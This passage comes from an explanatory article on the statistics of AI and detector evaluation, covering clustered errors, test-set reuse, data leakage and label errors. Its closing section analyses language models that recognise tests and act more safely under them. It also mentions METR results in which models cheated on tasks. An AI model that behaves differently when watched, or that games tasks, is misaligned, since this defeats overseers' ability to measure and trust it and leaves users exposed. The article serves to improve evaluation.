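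### Distributions that the tester writes

A tester who writes the distribution as a program, as Chaudhary and colleagues do for prompts, gets independent draws from that distribution. But the confidence interval holds only for the weights the programmer gave each kind of prompt, and the tester can't learn from more draws whether real users write such prompts. Prompts from a company's records are relevant, but they may be old, and many may come from the same few users, which would make them dependent.

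For this reason, guarantees for language models can quickly stop holding. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) prove upper limits on the error rate of models that judge whether another model's answer is safe. This error rate is an average over a distribution of prompts and answers, which depends on who writes the prompts and which model answers them. The distribution may include deliberate attacks, as long as the attacks in use follow the same distribution as those in the sample.

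If the prompts, the answering model or the model's settings change, Lamb and colleagues require a new computation with labelled data from the new distribution. An update to the answering model therefore invalidates the judge's certificate even if the judge stays the same. They do not address how much error such a change could add.

### Images that resemble one another

Suppose the 1,000 pedestrian images are 20 frames from each of 50 videos. If the detector misses the pedestrian in one frame, it will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next. Let m be the number of frames per video and ρ the correlation between the scores of two frames from the same video. A correlation of 0 means that the scores are unrelated, and 1 means that all frames of a video give the same result.

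If one score has variance σ², the sum of the scores in one video has variance

m·σ² + m(m − 1)·ρ·σ² = m·σ²·(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The second term on the left comes from the pairs of frames. If the videos are independent of one another, the average over all n frames has variance (σ²/n)·(1 + (m − 1)ρ). The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is called the design effect. The frames are worth as much as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

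independent images, which is the effective sample size. For ρ = 0.5 it takes these values:

| Videos | Frames per video | Frames in total | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 95 |
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 98 |
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 99.5 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 190 |

If the detector catches 930 of the first 1,000 frames, the evidence is only about as strong as 93 detections in 100 independent images, for which the interval was 0.861 to 0.971 and the verdict was "undecided". The usual calculation treats the frames as independent, so it gives a narrower interval of 0.912 to 0.945 and the verdict "satisfied".

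The tester needs more videos, because additional frames from the same videos hardly help. One video never gives more information than 1/ρ independent images, or two in this example. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same limit for people's judgments of AI answers.

Questions in language model tests are often correlated, because many refer to the same text or are variants of one template. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) presents a benchmark of roughly 5,000 questions on industrial maintenance, with about 45 derived from each rule. Because the average correlation is 0.896, the questions provide only about as much information as 130 independent ones. At an accuracy of 75%, accounting for this correlation increases the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, which is too wide to separate the three best models.

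### Guidance for language-model tests

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the effect of such groups from the scores themselves. (A standard error is an estimate of the typical error.) Write s_i for the score on question i and s̄ for the average score. Then

clustered SE² = usual SE² + (1/n²) · the sum of (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄),

where the sum covers all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. If the model tends to do well on all questions about one text and badly on all questions about another, most of these products are positive and the error grows. For DROP, a reading test, Miller found a clustered error 3.05 times the usual one. This means that the questions were worth only about a ninth of their number. For another reading test, RACE-H, the ratio was only 1.10. Repeated answers to the same question also form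 a group, so ten answers to each of 100 questions are not 1,000 independent results.

*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that makes these corrections by computing clustered standard errors and paired comparisons between models. It also states that most published results still lack error bars.

Miller's formulas need a large sample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows by simulation that the standard 95% interval contains the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 independent questions, and that the clustered version's coverage is also too low on small samples. For independent questions, Bowyer et al. recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one. They consider Clopper–Pearson too cautious, but their simulations average over all possible accuracies, which leaves open the objection that Wilson's coverage is too low at some accuracies. For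 grouped questions, they recommend a Bayesian model in which each group has its own difficulty. It was the only method that kept its stated coverage at every sample size, but they simulated the data from that same model.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) provides the most direct test of the corrections, using repeated draws of 100 school mathematics problems. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. The usual 95% interval hardly changed in width between the two designs, and it contained the true score in only 51% of the draws from ten templates. Resampling whole templates to estimate the error raised that share to 85%.

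A sample from very few groups contains too little information about how the groups differ. In an extreme case, Qiu drew 40 tasks from a single software project in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 projects. Resampling whole projects then never produced an interval containing the true score, because there was only one project to resample. Qiu instead estimates ρ from other data, such as earlier models' results, and widens the interval accordingly. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% for samples from few templates or projects, but coverage was as low as 76% for a score based on 16 attempts at each problem.

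The tester also has to decide what counts as a group. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares nine pairs of neighbouring models on a knowledge test. Four pairs are too close to rank if the questions are treated as independent, five if they are grouped by subdivisions of subjects, and all nine if they are grouped by difficulty. The last grouping is doubtful. Qiu warns that the formula can be applied to any grouping that explains differences in scores, even if the sampling procedure never drew those groups as units. If a tester draws questions one by one, the numbers of easy and hard questions vary by chance, but the usual standard error already includes this variation.

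### Using a test set more than once

Suppose a company measures 100 detectors on the same 1,000 pedestrian images and chooses the best. For a single detector, Okamoto's bound puts the estimate within 0.043 of the true value with 95% confidence. Dividing the permitted 5% failure probability among all 100 detectors widens the margin to 0.064, which is also valid for the chosen detector.

The calculation assumes that the 100 detectors do not depend on the test results. Developers usually look at one result before they build the next version, and the error can then be larger. Suppose the task is to predict 1,000 flips of a fair coin, so that every method has a true accuracy of 0.5. A developer submits 100 random lists of predictions and learns each list's score. The developer keeps the lists that score above one half, reverses the others, and predicts each flip by majority vote. The vote scores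 about 0.60 on average, so the error is well beyond the margin of 0.064. With 500 lists it scores about 0.71. A larger test set doesn't reduce this error if the number of submissions grows in proportion. With 1,000 lists and 10,000 flips, the vote again scores about 0.60.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, bound this error by counting the information that the developer receives. Whether a list scores above one half is one bit, so k such answers can lead to at most 2^k different final predictors. A margin that covers all of them is

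√( (k·ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

For k = 100, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.19. Choosing the best of 100 fixed detectors conveys only log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, which gives the bound of 0.064 above.

Lamb and colleagues use the same principle to test a judge on its own training data. They restrict what the judge learns to a very short code, only 80 bits in one case, and loosen the error bound as the code gets longer. If they choose among K settings after seeing the data, they add log₂ K bits, rounded up, to the code length. On about 300,000 examples, they prove that the best of these judges have error rates of at most 17% to 23%, depending on the model. With a standard fine-tuning method, the code takes at least 800,000 bits and the bound is 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

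Dwork and colleagues also describe a reusable holdout, a test set that reveals as little as possible. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, works like this:

1. The developer trains a detector on the training set and submits it.
2. The program compares the detector's score on the training set with its score on the holdout set, adding some random noise.
3. If the two are close, the developer learns only that they are close.
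4. If they are not, the developer receives the holdout score with noise added. (The paper's introduction has the training score here, which must be a slip, because the developer already knows it.)

The noise hides the effect of any single test item. The number of detectors that the program can safely check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them do much better on the training set than on the holdout set. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) mentions a related algorithm by Blum and Hardt that keeps the leaderboard of a machine-learning competition accurate.

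Retests of old benchmarks suggest that reuse did less harm than these calculations allow. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, collected new test images for a set of small pictures, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 4% to 10% across a broad range of models. The newest models lost less than older ones, whereas they should have lost the most if years of selection on the old images had caused the drop. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to small differences between the two distributions. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports the same pattern for a larger collection, with the models in almost exactly the same order on new and old images. A developer could still use the old test sets to choose between models, but not to state a model's accuracy on new pictures.

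Selection can also be hidden from outsiders. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) cites evidence that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release and published the best. Such variants tend to fail on the same questions, so the best of 27 needs only the correction for 5 to 19 independent attempts, depending on how similar the variants are. Outsiders don't know how similar they are, and usually don't know how many were tested. But ordinary sampling error was the bigger problem in the paper's own audit. Of 394 claims that a model outperforms the one ranked just below it on a public leaderboard, 391 lacked statistical support even without a correction for hidden variants.

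### Test data in the training set

A model may also have seen the test items themselves, because developers train language models on large parts of the web, including pages that contain benchmark questions and answers. If a share c of the test items leaked and the model gets all of those right, its measured accuracy is

c + (1 − c)·a,

where a is its accuracy on new items. A detector with a recall of 0.9 would score 0.93 if 30% of the test images had been in its training set. More images from the same source would include the same share of leaked ones and give the same wrong score.

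OpenAI found such leaks when it audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, and OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer usefully measured programming ability. To avoid leaks, testers can write new problems after the model's training has ended, or keep the problems secret. Comparing scores on old and new problems doesn't measure the leak exactly, because the new problems may also be harder, as the retests of image benchmarks showed.

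### Wrong labels and wrong scores

We have assumed so far that the oracle is infallible, but human labellers overlook pedestrians, and they tend to overlook those that a detector also finds hard to see. Suppose 1,000 images show a pedestrian, and the labeller misses 50 who are barely visible in the dark. The detector misses these 50 as well, and catches 880 of the other 950. Its measured recall is 880/950, or 0.926, because the calculation leaves out the 50 images the labeller missed. Its true recall is 880/1,000, or 0.88. With 100 times as many images and the same labeller, the tester would be almost certain, wrongly, that recall exceeds 0.9.

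Errors in the other direction make a system look worse than it is. If 5% of the images labelled "pedestrian" actually show statues or posters, a perfect detector scores 0.95.

A tester who knows how often the scoring goes wrong can correct for it. Let a be the probability that the scoring counts a failure as a success, and b the probability that it counts a success as a failure. If p is the true success rate, the measured rate is p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a, and therefore

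p = (measured rate − a) / (1 − a − b).

With a = 0.01, b = 0.05 and a measured rate of 0.93, the true rate is about 0.98. To estimate a and b, experts have to recheck a random sample of both successes and failures. This would miss the 50 overlooked pedestrians, who count as neither, so the tester would also have to recheck the images labelled "no pedestrian".

In SWE-bench Verified, the oracle is a set of automatic tests run on the model's program. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The 59.4% rate can't be extended to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI didn't choose the 138 at random. This selection also makes the audit unlikely to find tests that accept wrong solutions. Flawed tests also make leaks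 more harmful, since a model that has memorized the expected solution can pass a test that rejects other correct ones.

Sometimes the scoring rule is in dispute. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Its June 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol range from 11.3 hours, if attempts in which the model cheated count as failures, to more than 270 hours, if they count as successes. METR does not consider the results robust. More tasks would make each figure more precise but would not show which is right, because the two scoring rules correspond to different static formulas.

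### Systems that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently when there are signs of a test, such as an artificial-looking task or a computer with no real files on it. A pedestrian detector, by contrast, gives the same output for the same image whether or not anyone is testing it. So even if a tester draws users' requests at random from the true distribution, running them in an environment with signs of a test shows how the model answers under test conditions, which may differ from how it answers users.

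If the whole environment counts as part of the data item, the model receives different inputs in the test and in use, so the test data come from the wrong distribution. However, the total variation distance between the two distributions may be close to 1 if some detail always distinguishes the test from use, and then the general bound is too weak to limit how the model could behave in use.

Suppose a model answers 1% of requests harmfully when it classifies them as real, and none when it classifies them as tests. If it classifies 90% of test runs and 5% of real conversations as tests, the tester measures a harmful-answer rate of 0.1%, but the rate in real use is 0.95%. If the model classified every test run correctly, three million runs without a harmful answer would be no evidence about its behaviour outside tests.

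*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a small experiment on whether this happens. The experiment gives a model the same requests in neutral wording and in wording that suggests an evaluation, before and after the training that turns the model into an assistant. After this training, the ratio of the odds of a harmful answer under evaluation wording to the odds under neutral wording was about 0.37 times its earlier value, a shift towards safer answers under evaluation. The 95% interval is wide, roughly 0.16 to 0.88, because the 1,680 trials come from only 20 different requests. Since the wording itself suggests an evaluation, the result doesn't show how often models recognise a test without such a hint.

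Kaur argues that if a model recognises the test once and then behaves accordingly throughout, the total information from any number of trials is limited. Suppose an unsafe model has a probability of 0.8 of noticing the test and giving only safe answers, while a safe model always gives safe answers. A perfect record is then at least 0.8 times as probable from the unsafe model as from the safe one. After a million safe answers, a tester who began with even odds must still assign a probability of at least 0.8/1.8, or 44%, to the model being unsafe.

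More varied trials help only if they make the test harder to recognise. Testers can remove the signs of a test that they know about and compare the model's answers with and without them, as the experiment on wording does, but the model may react to others they have not thought of. They can also check a random sample of real conversations after release. Those are draws from the true distribution under the true conditions, but by then any harmful answers have already reached users.
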